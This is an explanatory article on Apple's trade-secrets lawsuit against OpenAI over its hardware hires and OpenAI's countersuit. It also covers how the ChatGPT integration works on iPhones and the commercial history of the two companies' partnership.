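# What the Apple–OpenAI trade-secrets litigation means for ChatGPT on iPhone and for OpenAI's hardware

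## What is a trade-secrets case, and how did Apple and OpenAI come to be in one?

*Apple v. Liu* is a lawsuit in the federal court for the Northern District of California about the consumer devices that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is developing. Apple accuses OpenAI of building its hardware business on stolen Apple secrets, and OpenAI now accuses Apple of taking OpenAI's. The two companies are also partners, because Apple has built ChatGPT into the iPhone's software. iPhone users and people waiting for OpenAI's first device will want to know whether ChatGPT will stay on the iPhone and whether the device will arrive.

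Apple has tried to keep its ChatGPT agreement with OpenAI out of the lawsuit. Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) states in a footnote that the companies' written agreement on ChatGPT "is not at issue here". The lawsuit could still affect OpenAI's device, because Apple wants orders barring OpenAI from possessing or using the disputed information, and such orders could cover whatever OpenAI has built with it. How far a judge could go depends on rules that apply to any company whose engineers leave for a competitor.

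### How the partners became opponents

The dispute began with people who moved from Apple to OpenAI. Tang Tan, who ran product design for the iPhone and the Apple Watch, told his superiors in late 2023 that he was leaving. Apple let him stay until February 2024 to manage the handover. According to Gurman (2026), in *OpenAI engineer’s ‘LOL’ moment set stage for legal fight with Apple*, Tan had already begun work on a hardware venture with Jony Ive, Apple's former head of design, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. That venture became io Products. Its founders also included Evans Hankey, who had succeeded Ive at Apple, and Scott Cannon, a former Apple manufacturing manager. After OpenAI bought io, Tan became OpenAI's chief hardware officer.

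Many others followed him, and by July 2026 Apple counted more than four hundred of its former employees at OpenAI. Apple says it wrote to OpenAI in February 2026 to ask what precautions the company was taking with Apple's confidential information, and that OpenAI never answered. Five months later Apple sued OpenAI, io Products, Tan and Chang Liu, an iPhone engineer who had left for OpenAI in January. OpenAI responded that it has "no interest in other companies' trade secrets".

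The main dates are these:

- 2024: Apple and OpenAI announce a partnership to bring ChatGPT into Siri and Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, as recounted in JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit*.
- May 2025: OpenAI announces its purchase of io Products for about $6.5 billion.
- 10 July 2026: Apple files its suit.
- 14 October 2026: Judge Edward Davila holds a conference with both sides and tells them to plan for a trial in July 2027, as Mendes reported in *Apple and OpenAI trade secrets lawsuit now has an official trial date* (2026).
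- 27 November 2026: OpenAI files its countersuit, the subject of The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026).
- 19 July 2027: the trial begins, on the schedule that Davila made official on 28 October 2026.

The case may settle before the last of these dates. JURIST cites two earlier disputes over departing engineers that ended in settlements. Waymo, the self-driving car company, settled with Uber in 2018, and Apple settled in 2024 with Rivos, a chip start-up it had sued in 2022.

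### What a plaintiff has to prove

Apple's main claims rest on the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), which Congress passed in 2016. Before then, only the Attorney General could bring a civil case under the federal trade-secrets statute. The Congressional Research Service (2024) wrote that the DTSA "dramatically increased" the options for civil enforcement by letting victims sue. Apple brought four claims under the act, one each against Liu, Tan, OpenAI and io Products. It also brought two claims for breach of contract, against Liu and Tan alone.

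Under the DTSA, a plaintiff must show that it had a secret, that it took reasonable care to protect it, and that the defendant misappropriated it. Congress defined each of these terms in 18 U.S.C. § 1839.

A trade secret can be almost any business, technical or engineering information, such as a prototype, process, formula or compilation of data. It must have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. A shape that anyone can measure on a finished phone stops being a secret when the phone goes on sale, but the method of mass-producing that shape cheaply may remain one for years.

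The owner must also have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret. Apple points to the confidentiality agreement its employees sign, file stores that only a project's staff may open, and its contracts with suppliers. The measures need not be perfect, so a single gap in security does not by itself end the legal protection.

A person misappropriates a trade secret by acquiring it while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means. Congress listed theft, bribery, misrepresentation and espionage as improper, along with breaking a duty of secrecy or persuading someone else to break one. Disclosing or using a secret without consent after learning it under a duty of confidence is also misappropriation. Taking a product apart to see how it works is lawful, and so is arriving at the same idea independently.

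According to the American law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Apple can succeed without proving that OpenAI ever used what its employees took, because improper acquisition is enough. Apple must still show that the misappropriation caused or threatened harm, a requirement the firm takes from *InteliClear v. ETC Global Holdings*, a 2020 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states.

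The DTSA also applies to conduct abroad if the offender is an American company, or if someone did something in the United States to further the offence. Apple relies on this rule for its allegations about overseas suppliers.

### The engineer and the spreadsheet

A hypothetical example shows what an employee may and may not take to a new job. An engineer spends six years designing batteries for a phone maker, then joins a start-up that is working on a rival device. She has a feel for how cells swell in the heat, knows a sensible order in which to run tests, and can spot a poor sample from a supplier. These are general skills that any good battery engineer has or could acquire, so she is free to use them for any employer.

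On her last evening she also copies a spreadsheet of test results for a battery that her employer has not released. Her employer kept the file on a restricted server, a competitor could save months of work by reading it, and she had promised in writing to keep such information confidential. If she uses those figures to design the start-up's battery, she has used a trade secret in breach of her duty. Copying the file against her employer's rules may be enough for a claim, even if she never uses it. The start-up could also be liable if its managers know, or ought to know, where the figures came from. It would be lawful for them to buy the phone maker's existing products and measure the batteries inside.

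The case is harder if she copies nothing and only remembers what she learned. Congress defined a trade secret to include intangible information, however it is stored, so memorizing exact figures does not make them hers. But she will also remember which adhesives failed and which suppliers were unreliable, and she can hardly forget that. Apple claims this kind of knowledge, which it calls "negative know-how", as a trade secret, along with its understanding of how its suppliers, factories and design teams work together.

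Lowenstein Sandler expects that OpenAI may argue that some of what Apple calls secret is the ordinary expertise of experienced people, or something its suppliers could do anyway. CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* (2026) reports a related allegation OpenAI has already made, that Apple has put itself in a position to accuse "virtually any departing employee" of theft. Apple's broader categories of know-how will probably be the more difficult part of its case, because a memory is much harder to argue about than a downloaded file.

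### Leaving for a competitor in California

The phone maker in the example could not have stopped its engineer from taking the new job. In many American states, courts will enforce a noncompete, an employee's promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving, if its terms are reasonable. California has rejected that approach since 1872. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code, reproduced in the California Code (2024), voids any contract that restrains a person from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. The exceptions are narrow and mainly cover owners who sell a business or partners who part ways.

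The leading decision on how strictly to read that section is the Supreme Court of California's *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2008). Raymond Edwards, a tax manager at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, had agreed that for eighteen months after leaving he would not do the same kind of work for his recent clients, and that for a year he would not solicit his office's clients. He could still work as an accountant for anyone else. Andersen argued that section 16600 banned only contracts that shut a person out of a profession altogether, and the Ninth Circuit had already accepted an exception for narrower restraints. The California court rejected that exception and held the agreement invalid.

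Earlier California decisions, however, had allowed restraints that an employer needs to protect trade secrets. In a footnote, the Supreme Court of California declined to say how far that exception goes, because Edwards had not raised it. State legislators have since strengthened the general rule against noncompetes. From January 2024, courts must void an employee's noncompete "no matter how narrowly tailored", unless an exception in the code applies. A companion provision, section 16600.1, makes it unlawful even to put such a clause in an employment contract, as the California Workplace Law Blog's *New California Law Makes Non-Compete Agreements Unlawful, Not Just Void* (2023) explained.

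Apple relies on its employees' promise to keep its secrets. The clauses it quotes from its employment agreement forbid people to use or disclose its confidential information or to take documents with them, but they don't forbid anyone to join OpenAI. Apple's lawyers conceded that, with four hundred former Apple employees at OpenAI, it is "not surprising" that some people there know Apple's secrets. They allege that OpenAI and its staff went on to exploit that knowledge.

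Congress respected the same freedom when it wrote the DTSA. Under section 1836 of the U.S. Code, a judge may order a defendant to stop an actual or threatened misappropriation, but may not prevent a person from taking a job. The judge may attach conditions to the job, such as keeping the battery engineer away from battery design for a while, but only if there is evidence that the engineer threatens to misuse a secret, not merely because she knows one. The order also must not conflict with state laws that protect the right to work, so section 16600 matters even in a federal case. Even a complete victory for Apple would therefore be very unlikely to remove its former staff from OpenAI, though it could restrict what they may use there and perhaps what some of them may work on.

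### Orders and procedures before trial

More than a year separates Apple's suit from the trial date, which is long enough for a company to finish a product and sell it. A plaintiff who cannot wait may ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that binds a party until trial, before anyone has decided the facts. The US Supreme Court stated the test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute over the Navy's sonar exercises and the harm they might do to whales. The party that wants the order must show that:

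1. it is likely to win the case;
2. it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
3. the balance of hardships between the parties tips in its favour;
4. the order is in the public interest.

Irreparable harm is harm that money cannot later put right. Trade secrets fit this definition well, because nobody can make a published secret secret again. A defendant can reply that the plaintiff's loss is commercial and that a jury can put a price on it. In *Winter*, the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to show that irreparable harm is likely, whereas the Ninth Circuit had required only that it be possible. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind Davila's court, still allows some flexibility on the merits. "Serious questions" about who should win can be enough if the hardships tip sharply towards the plaintiff, and the plaintiff also shows that irreparable harm is likely and that the order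 is in the public interest.

Apple asked for a preliminary injunction in its complaint, but that request alone does not require the judge to rule. A plaintiff must also file a motion and evidence. The DTSA also allows a harsher measure, the court-ordered seizure of property without warning the other side, but only in "extraordinary circumstances" and under a separate, longer list of conditions.

Much of the evidence has to come from the opponent through discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant documents and testify under oath. Apple relies heavily on this because it built its complaint from its own laptops and server logs and admits that it has almost no view of what happened inside OpenAI. Lowenstein Sandler expects Apple to seek recruiting records, interview materials, employees' messages and product-development documents, and to ask for broader orders if it finds more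 there. On 13 October a federal judge told OpenAI to produce some documents on a faster timetable and called Apple's worries about preserving evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*.

A defendant may try to end a case earlier by filing a motion to dismiss, arguing that the plaintiff would have no valid claim even if every fact in the complaint were true. The judge assumes those facts are true and hears no witnesses, so a plaintiff who survives the motion hasn't proved anything yet. The judge can also dismiss some claims and let the others continue.

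A counterclaim is a defendant's own claim against the plaintiff, brought in the same case. OpenAI signalled one at the October conference. Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reported that OpenAI told the court a former employee had taken confidential files about an unreleased product to Apple, and asked for time to investigate. OpenAI filed its countersuit six weeks later. The countersuit does not depend on the outcome of Apple's suit, and a jury could find for both companies, one of them or neither. To win on its trade-secret claims, OpenAI must prove the same things Apple must prove on its own claims: that it had an identifiable secret, that it took reasonable care to protect it, and that the other company misappropriated it.

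## How does ChatGPT work on an iPhone?

Apple's lawyers kept the ChatGPT agreement out of the case, but ChatGPT is the only part of the two companies' relationship that most iPhone owners see. The iPhone's software includes a ChatGPT integration that lets them ask Siri, Apple's assistant, a question and get ChatGPT's answer without opening another app. They can also use OpenAI's ChatGPT app, available in Apple's App Store, and deal with OpenAI directly.

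### The integration and the app

iPhone owners have been able to use the ChatGPT integration without installing the ChatGPT app since iOS 18.2, a December 2024 version of the iPhone's operating system, according to Vikhyat's *How to Use ChatGPT on iPhone with Apple Intelligence*. OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence* describes signing in to the app and connecting an account to the integration as separate steps, so a person can be signed in to one while using the other anonymously.

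The ChatGPT integration is part of Apple Intelligence, which, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, works only on the iPhone 15 Pro, the 15 Pro Max and models from the iPhone 16 onwards. The current system, iOS 27, runs on models as old as the iPhone 11, but the owner of a standard iPhone 15 or an older model can use ChatGPT only through the app or a web browser. The integration also works only where OpenAI offers ChatGPT, and users must be at least thirteen, or older in some countries.

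Apple calls the integration the "ChatGPT extension". An extension is an outside service that a user can connect to Apple Intelligence. The ChatGPT extension stays off until the user turns it on in Settings.

### One request, step by step

How an iPhone handles a request depends on which version of Siri it has. Apple released iOS 27 to the public on 14 September 2026 with a new version called Siri AI, which is still in beta. AppleInsider's *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (2026) called it a "long-awaited overhaul" of the assistant. iPhones set to an unsupported language keep the older Siri, as do iPhones in the European Union, where Apple did not release Siri AI at launch.

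Suppose a tenant has her lease open on the screen and asks the older Siri what it says about leaving early. Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, a legal notice from December 2025, and OpenAI's setup page together give these steps:

1. The software checks whether she asked for ChatGPT by name. "Ask ChatGPT what this lease says about leaving early" counts as an explicit request.
2. If she did not name ChatGPT, the software works out whether ChatGPT might have a useful answer. If so, Siri asks whether she would like to use it.
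3. She agrees or declines. She can turn this question off for ordinary requests. On iOS 26, the previous version, an explicit request also skips it, but Siri still asks before sending a photo or file, so OpenAI does not get the lease without her permission.
4. The phone sends her question, the lease and a few technical details to OpenAI.
5. Siri shows her ChatGPT's answer.

Siri AI can answer questions about whatever is on the screen, so it would normally deal with the tenant's lease without ChatGPT. It sends ChatGPT a prompt, photo or file only if she asks for ChatGPT's answer, and Apple has removed the setting that let requests go to ChatGPT automatically. This gives her more control, but it makes ChatGPT less prominent, because users now have to remember that it is there, whereas the older Siri suggested it.

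### What OpenAI receives and may keep

Along with the question and the lease, OpenAI receives the tenant's time zone, country, device type and language, and the name of the feature she used. Apple hides her IP address (the number that identifies her internet connection) but shares her general location, which OpenAI can use to prevent fraud and comply with local law.

If she has not connected a ChatGPT account, OpenAI gets nothing tied to her Apple Account, may use the lease only to answer her question, may not store the lease or the answer unless the law requires it, and may not train its models on her request. Apple's legal notice setting these terms predates Siri AI, but Apple repeats them in its guide to iOS 27, so they still apply. OpenAI makes the same promises about storage and training in *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple’s integrations*, a page that still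 refers to iOS 18. Users cannot inspect OpenAI's servers, so they have to trust the two companies on this.

Once she connects an account, her ChatGPT settings and OpenAI's policies apply instead. OpenAI may log the request, the attachment and the session history and use them to train its models. It also saves the conversation in her ChatGPT history. She can opt out of training through the "Improve the model for everyone" setting, or use Temporary Chat, which keeps conversations out of her history and OpenAI's training data. Connecting also gives her access to OpenAI's more powerful models and any features she already pays for.

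The stricter terms can also stop applying without the tenant noticing. If the tenant starts a conversation through Siri with no account and continues it in the ChatGPT app or on the website, OpenAI handles the conversation under its ordinary privacy policy.

Apple keeps some records of its own, such as the number of requests a user sends to ChatGPT and their approximate size. It may keep more for requests made through Siri. Under Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, which dates from February 2026 and so also predates Siri AI, the company may keep transcripts of Siri requests for up to two years. It files them under a random identifier that changes several times an hour, not under the user's Apple Account. In the privacy settings, users can turn on a log of what leaves their phone. According to a September 2026 notice from Apple, the log includes requests to extensions.

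### The features that use ChatGPT

Apple added ChatGPT to the iPhone in two main stages, with iOS 18.2 in December 2024 and iOS 26 in September 2025. Apple skipped from 18 to 26 because it switched to numbering its systems by year. MacDailyNews' *How to use ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence on iPhone* (2024) lists the features that came with iOS 18.2, which are the first three below.

- Siri (iOS 18.2): ChatGPT answers questions that a user passes to it through Siri, including questions about photos and documents.
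- Writing Tools (iOS 18.2): a command called Compose has ChatGPT write text, or make an image, from a description. It works in Apple's apps, such as Notes and Messages, and in many others.
- Visual Intelligence (iOS 18.2): the user points the camera at an object and asks ChatGPT about it.
- Image Playground (iOS 26): Apple's picture-making app can pass a request to ChatGPT, which draws in almost any style. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Brings Major Improvements to Image Playground* warned that people with free accounts would probably get only one or two images before reaching their limit.
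- Shortcuts (iOS 26): in this app for automating tasks, users can choose ChatGPT as the model that handles a step, in place of one of Apple's. Apple labels it the "Extension Model".

With iOS 27, Apple's own AI has taken over much of this work. 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 beta 2 includes Write with Siri* (2026) found that a prompt to write with Siri had replaced the Writing Tools panel. Apps hide their Writing Tools button on phones with Siri AI because, Apple told developers, Siri AI "offers broader functionality". The Camera app now has a Siri mode in which Siri identifies plants, animals and landmarks itself, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Camera App Gets Siri Mode, Updated UI* (2026). OpenAI's instructions for using ChatGPT with the camera now cover only phones without Siri AI.

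Image Playground can still send requests to an extension, but users have less reason to use one. Realistic pictures used to require ChatGPT, but AppleInsider reports that Apple's own model can make them in iOS 27.

People with a new iPhone in the United States therefore rely on the integration much less than they did a year earlier. In France, the same phone still has the older Siri, which offers ChatGPT when it might help.

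### Which model answers in the new Siri

Siri AI answers with Apple's own models, called Apple Foundation Models. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced in a joint statement published by Google (2026) that the next generation of these models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology", under a multi-year deal. Apple describes them as a family of five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". According to iDrop News' *Siri Isn’t Gemini*, Google helped build the models to Apple's specifications, which makes them "cousins of Gemini" and not copies. That account is closer to Apple's description than the simplified claim, made by Biswas in *I tried using ChatGPT inside the new Siri AI app* and by other writers, that Gemini powers Siri.

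Some of these models run on the phone. Larger ones run on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing requests on remote servers without storing them. When Apple (2026) introduced Siri AI in June, it promised that personal data processed there would not be accessible "to Apple or anyone else", and that outside experts could verify this. Apple has extended the system to outside cloud companies, as Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) reported, so some of the servers may belong to Google.

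The software chooses among Apple's models for each request. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, said the aim is to get the best response with the least delay. Subramanya also said the most powerful model, AFM Cloud Pro, is comparable in quality to Google's leading Gemini models. Siri AI can search the web if a question requires current information.

This automatic sorting never sends requests to ChatGPT. The user has to ask for ChatGPT by name or select it in the new, chatbot-like Siri app. In the beta, according to 9to5Mac's *Siri AI app on iOS 27 lets users easily switch*, the user pressed and held the text field, tapped "Ask…" and picked either Siri or ChatGPT. The app went back to Siri afterwards, and ChatGPT had no access to the user's earlier conversation with Siri. Biswas, who tried the feature on an iPhone, thought these quirks kept it from replacing the ChatGPT app.

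Some people will still want ChatGPT for harder work. The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri* cites an early reviewer who judged Siri AI to be about six months behind the leading chatbots and unable to handle research, programming or data analysis. The reviewer used a test version from the summer, so the gap may have changed since then.

### Other companies' chatbots

As of early December 2026, ChatGPT appears to be the only outside chatbot that users can select within Siri. In March, MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Apple planned to let people with the Gemini app or Anthropic's Claude app send Siri requests to those chatbots. Users would choose among the chatbots in a settings menu called Extensions. Apple built the system but did not show it at its developer conference in June, according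 to The Next Web.

On the day Apple released iOS 27, MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) reported more evidence, in code that a researcher known as "pdfu" had found in the new system. One mechanism, Model Delegation, would let Claude appear in Siri in the same way as ChatGPT. Unused code is weak evidence of a launch, because companies often postpone or abandon features they have built. Apple's next big update, iOS 27.2, arrived on 26 October. Pandey's *Everything new in iOS 27.2* (2026) highlighted additional languages for Siri AI. The setup instructions in Apple's current guide still name only one chatbot, ChatGPT.

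For now, iPhone users who want Claude or Gemini have to open those apps. They would have to do the same for ChatGPT if the integration ended and Apple didn't replace it.

### What a user would lose with either route

If the dispute ended the integration, the practical effect would depend on the phone and on how its owner uses ChatGPT. The app and the integration overlap a good deal. For instance, iPhone Life's *How to Upload an Image to ChatGPT & Ask Questions About It* shows how to photograph something in the ChatGPT app on iOS 27.2 and ask about it, much as you can with Visual Intelligence. The table shows what would change if only one of the two remained.

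| What the user does now | Only the app remains | Only the integration remains |
|---|---|---|
| Asks ChatGPT a question through Siri | Lost; the user opens the app instead | Kept |
| Uses ChatGPT in Writing Tools or Visual Intelligence, on a phone without Siri AI | Lost; the user copies text or photos into the app | Kept |
| Chooses ChatGPT in Image Playground | Lost | Kept |
| Uses ChatGPT without an account, under Apple's limits on storage and training | Lost | Kept |
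| Uses ChatGPT on an iPhone that lacks Apple Intelligence | Kept | Lost, except in a web browser |
| Returns to saved ChatGPT conversations on the phone | Kept | Lost, except in a web browser |

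## What did Apple and OpenAI each get from their partnership?

Apple got a leading chatbot for its customers without paying for it. OpenAI got a place in the iPhone's software, but it has since told a court that this brought in far fewer users than it expected. The contract is secret, though the companies have disclosed a few of its terms in announcements and court papers. Other reported terms come from journalists' unnamed sources.

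### The terms of the agreement

The companies announced the partnership on 10 June 2024, at Apple's annual developer conference. In its announcement, OpenAI (2024) said that Apple's customers would get free access to ChatGPT, which then ran on the GPT-4o model. It did not mention any payment between the companies.

Information about the financial terms therefore comes from news reports. Gurman (2024), in *Apple isn’t paying OpenAI to use ChatGPT*, cited people briefed on the deal who said Apple pays OpenAI nothing. Apple believed that putting OpenAI's brand and technology on hundreds of millions of devices was worth at least as much to OpenAI as cash. Both companies declined to comment. Two years later, 9to5Mac's *OpenAI preparing ‘legal action’ against Apple over Siri partnership* gave the same account but added that Apple takes a cut of ChatGPT subscriptions people buy on their iPhones.

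OpenAI also has to pay for the computing. In 2024 it rented servers from Microsoft to run ChatGPT, so each question from an iPhone added to its bill. It got little in return from users without an account, who paid no subscription fee and provided no data for training its models.

Exclusivity is the best-documented term, because both companies have discussed it in court. They argued in 2025 that no exclusivity deal prevents Apple from adding other chatbots to Siri, according to MacRumors' *Apple and OpenAI Must Face xAI Lawsuit Over Siri Integration* (2025). MacDailyNews' *OpenAI says Apple’s ChatGPT integration 'dramatically underperformed'* (2026), citing later court papers, reported that OpenAI had asked for two years of exclusivity and Apple refused. The contract lets Apple integrate products with similar functions, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI визнала слабкий попит на ChatGPT в інтеграції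 із Siri* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same papers.

In practice, OpenAI has had roughly what it asked for, since Apple does not appear to have added another chatbot to Siri yet. But Apple was free to add one at any time, so OpenAI could not count on keeping its position.

The length of the agreement and the terms for renewing or ending it are not public. OpenAI asked for two years of exclusivity, which suggests that it expected the partnership to last at least that long. But Apple turned the request down, so the request is weak evidence of what the contract contains.

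### How each company hoped to earn from it

OpenAI wanted iPhone owners to use ChatGPT and some of them to become subscribers. Apple let people subscribe from the iPhone's Settings app, which OpenAI reportedly thought could bring in billions of dollars a year. OpenAI also expected a "halo effect" from its association with Apple's brand.

When someone subscribes to ChatGPT on an iPhone using Apple's payment system, Apple keeps a commission and passes the rest to OpenAI. Apple gets nothing if the person subscribes on OpenAI's website.

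Suppose a customer subscribes to ChatGPT for a year at $20 a month, the price of its cheapest paid plan when Gurman described the deal in 2024. Apple's standard commission on App Store subscriptions has long been 30% for the first year and 15% after that. Prices and rates vary by country and may have changed, and Apple could have agreed a special rate with OpenAI. On these assumptions, the two companies would split the money as follows, before tax and the cost of running ChatGPT.

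| Where the customer subscribes | Customer pays in a year | Apple keeps | OpenAI keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| On an iPhone, first year | $240 | $72 | $168 |
| On an iPhone, each later year | $240 | $36 | $204 |
| On OpenAI's website | $240 | $0 | $240 |

OpenAI has to pay a card processor for subscriptions bought on its website. If that costs about 3%, or $7 a year, OpenAI is still about $65 better off in the first year when a customer subscribes there.

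The integration helps OpenAI only if it attracts people who would not otherwise have paid. OpenAI earns less from a customer who would have subscribed on the web but uses the Settings app instead. The $168 from one new subscriber makes up for between two and three customers who switch this way.

OpenAI's hopes were ambitious. To bring in $2 billion a year at $240 per subscriber, the integration would have had to produce more than eight million subscribers who paid all year. Apple's first-year commission on those sales would have been $600 million, so Apple had some reason to want ChatGPT to sell well.

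Apple also made the deal because an advanced chatbot might persuade people to spend more time on their iPhones or buy newer ones. In the longer run, according to Gurman, Apple wanted a share of whatever AI companies earned from chatbots on its devices. It received billions of dollars a year from its search deal with Google, and it worried that chatbots would draw people away from search engines. Apple planned to offer several chatbots, starting with ChatGPT, much as its Safari browser offers a choice of search engines. In June 2024, it was already discussing Gemini with Google and expected an agreement that year.

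### What the integration brought OpenAI

Neither company has published how many people use the integration or how many subscriptions it has produced. The best evidence is OpenAI's own description of the results in court papers that became public on 23 September 2026. OpenAI filed them in an antitrust case that Elon Musk's company xAI brought over the partnership. Musk's companies had resolved their claims against Apple earlier that month but were still pursuing OpenAI, according to *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* (Katz, 2026).

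Within a month of the December 2024 launch, OpenAI thought the integration was off to a slow start and cut its forecast of the extra weekly users it would bring. By the summer of 2025, it had concluded that the integration was "dramatically underperforming". It also called the integration "persistently underperforming" in the papers, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT in Siri 'Persistently Underperforming,' Says OpenAI* (2026). The published summaries do not give the original or reduced forecast.

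OpenAI partly blamed the setup, since people had to go through several steps to turn ChatGPT on. It also told the court that Apple Intelligence as a whole "saw minimal usage", as quoted in TechRadar's *‘Apple Intelligence saw minimal usage’*. Apple could have dealt with the first problem by making ChatGPT easier to find. But if hardly anyone was using Apple Intelligence, featuring ChatGPT more prominently in it might not have helped OpenAI much.

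OpenAI had a reason to play down the integration, because it was asking the court to decide the antitrust case before trial (Mendes, 2026, *OpenAI says Apple Intelligence users showed little interest in ChatGPT integration*). It argued that the partnership had not given it an unfair advantage and pointed out that its market share had been falling while competitors gained users, according to *关系是这样破裂的？* (2026), from the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技. Weak iPhone results support that argument. Still, OpenAI says it cut its forecast seven months before xAI sued, so if the date is right, the disappointment came before the lawsuit.

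ChatGPT was the most popular app in the App Store for most of the two years to May 2026, according to *Gurman Reports that OpenAI Is Unhappy With Apple Deal* (2026), a post on the long-running Apple blog Daring Fireball. The post argued that ChatGPT's place in Siri "couldn't have hurt", but accepted that nobody can say how much it helped. OpenAI may therefore have gained some customers through Apple whom it could not trace to the integration.

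### Devices and departures

Apple and OpenAI were already on the way to becoming competitors when they announced their partnership. Altman had been working with Tan and Ive on what became io Products since at least four months earlier. It is unclear how much Apple knew about this when it signed the ChatGPT agreement. OpenAI bought io in 2025, five months after ChatGPT arrived in Siri, and kept hiring from Apple.

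By May 2026, Apple executives had been "fuming for more than a year" about OpenAI's recruiting tactics, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by 9to5Mac. Gurman reported in July that most of the recruits came from Apple's hardware engineering division, run by John Ternus, whom Apple had chosen as its next chief executive. OpenAI attracted them with higher salaries and stock options than Apple paid.

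In June 2026 OpenAI hired Paul Meade, who led Apple's work on smart glasses. Apple made Meade leave quickly, without the long handover it had allowed Tan. By then Apple was developing glasses, AirPods with cameras and home devices, so it was losing engineers to a company that might soon sell similar products.

OpenAI sees Apple's suit as an attempt to stop people from leaving for a competitor, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He’s ‘Likely’ to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). The departures alone do not give Apple a legal claim.

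### Apple's deal with Google

Apple and Google announced their multi-year Gemini agreement on 12 January 2026. In the joint statement published by Google, Apple said it had chosen Google "after careful evaluation" because Google's technology was the most capable foundation for Apple's own models.

Apple and Google did not publish the price of their Gemini deal. The Express Tribune's *Apple partners with Google to power AI Siri using Gemini models* cited earlier reports that Apple could pay about $1 billion a year. The Decoder's *New Apple-Google deal pushes ChatGPT to the sidelines on iPhone* (2026) cited Financial Times and Bloomberg reports that the contract was worth several billion dollars. The figures are compatible because the agreement runs for several years, but Apple has confirmed neither.

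Apple reportedly pays Google a large fee for technology that works inside Siri under Apple's name, which gives Google a reliable income from Apple's AI features. OpenAI receives no fee, but its brand appears on the iPhone and it can sell subscriptions to the people who see it. This arrangement would have suited OpenAI if enough of them had subscribed, but most did not pay, and OpenAI had to cover the cost of answering their questions.

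Apple said that the Google deal would not affect the ChatGPT integration. The Decoder doubted this, given the sums involved. The integration survived, though Siri AI has reduced its role.

Within days of the announcement that Google would supply Apple's custom models, a person close to OpenAI told the Financial Times that OpenAI had made "a conscious decision" in the autumn of 2025 not to take that job, and was concentrating on its own devices. In May 2026, Bloomberg's sources gave another reason, saying OpenAI "felt burned" by its first deal with Apple. Daring Fireball remarked that OpenAI's story would be easier to believe if the company had told it before the Google announcement, "not months later".

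A version of the story had come out in January, so OpenAI did not invent it in May. But it came out only after Apple had chosen Google, and the newspapers did not name their sources. Both reasons could be true. Apple has not said publicly whether it offered OpenAI the work.

The Decoder also speculated that Apple may have seen OpenAI's device project as a bigger threat than Google's Pixel phones. This fits the timing, since by January 2026 OpenAI had owned io for months and was hiring the people who designed Apple's products.

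### OpenAI's complaints and the threat of legal action

The complaints about ChatGPT became public on 14 May 2026. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's lawyers were working with an outside law firm on possible action against Apple (Bloomberg Law also carried the story, as *Apple-OpenAI Alliance Frays, Setting Up Possible Legal Fight*, 2026). One option was to send Apple a formal notice alleging breach of contract, without necessarily suing at first. OpenAI had not made a final decision and still hoped to settle the matter out of court.

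An OpenAI employee gave a similar account to The Information, in *OpenAI’s Apple Partnership Sours*. The employee said OpenAI had spent the past few months trying to improve the relationship, and would prefer not to take legal action but would not rule it out. *OpenAI weighs legal action against Apple as partnership sours* reports that both companies declined to comment on the record. The evidence for Apple's view is therefore mostly its earlier statements and what it did with ChatGPT.

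OpenAI's main complaint was that Apple had done too little with ChatGPT. It had expected the chatbot to appear in more of Apple's apps and to have a prominent place in Siri. An unnamed executive told Bloomberg that OpenAI had done everything it could with the product, but Apple had not "even made an honest effort".

Apple did extend the integration in September 2025, however, adding ChatGPT to Image Playground and Shortcuts, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it made no effort. Apple's own rebuilt Siri was also about two years late, and Daring Fireball pointed out that Apple, too, had expected AI to reach more of its apps by then.

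The executive also complained that Apple would not reveal exactly what the product would be before OpenAI agreed to the deal, and had asked OpenAI to take "a leap of faith". This may explain why OpenAI was surprised by how many steps users had to go through. But OpenAI announced in June 2024 that Siri would ask permission before sending a question to ChatGPT, so it knew about at least one of those steps from the beginning.

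Apple's interest in other chatbots also caused tension. OpenAI's executives had worried that Apple would move quickly to another partner. In a 2025 court filing quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Apple Denies Harming Musk's xAI by Teaming Up With OpenAI* (2025), Apple's lawyers said it was "widely known" that the company planned to work with other chatbots. The OpenAI executive accepted that the partnership was never meant to be exclusive, and said that these plans were not the reason for the possible legal action.

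To win a breach-of-contract case, OpenAI would have to identify a promise that Apple broke. Daring Fireball noted that Bloomberg's sources had not named one. OpenAI's expectation of better placement in Siri does not entitle it to that placement, and without seeing the contract, nobody outside the two companies can tell whether Apple promised more than it delivered.

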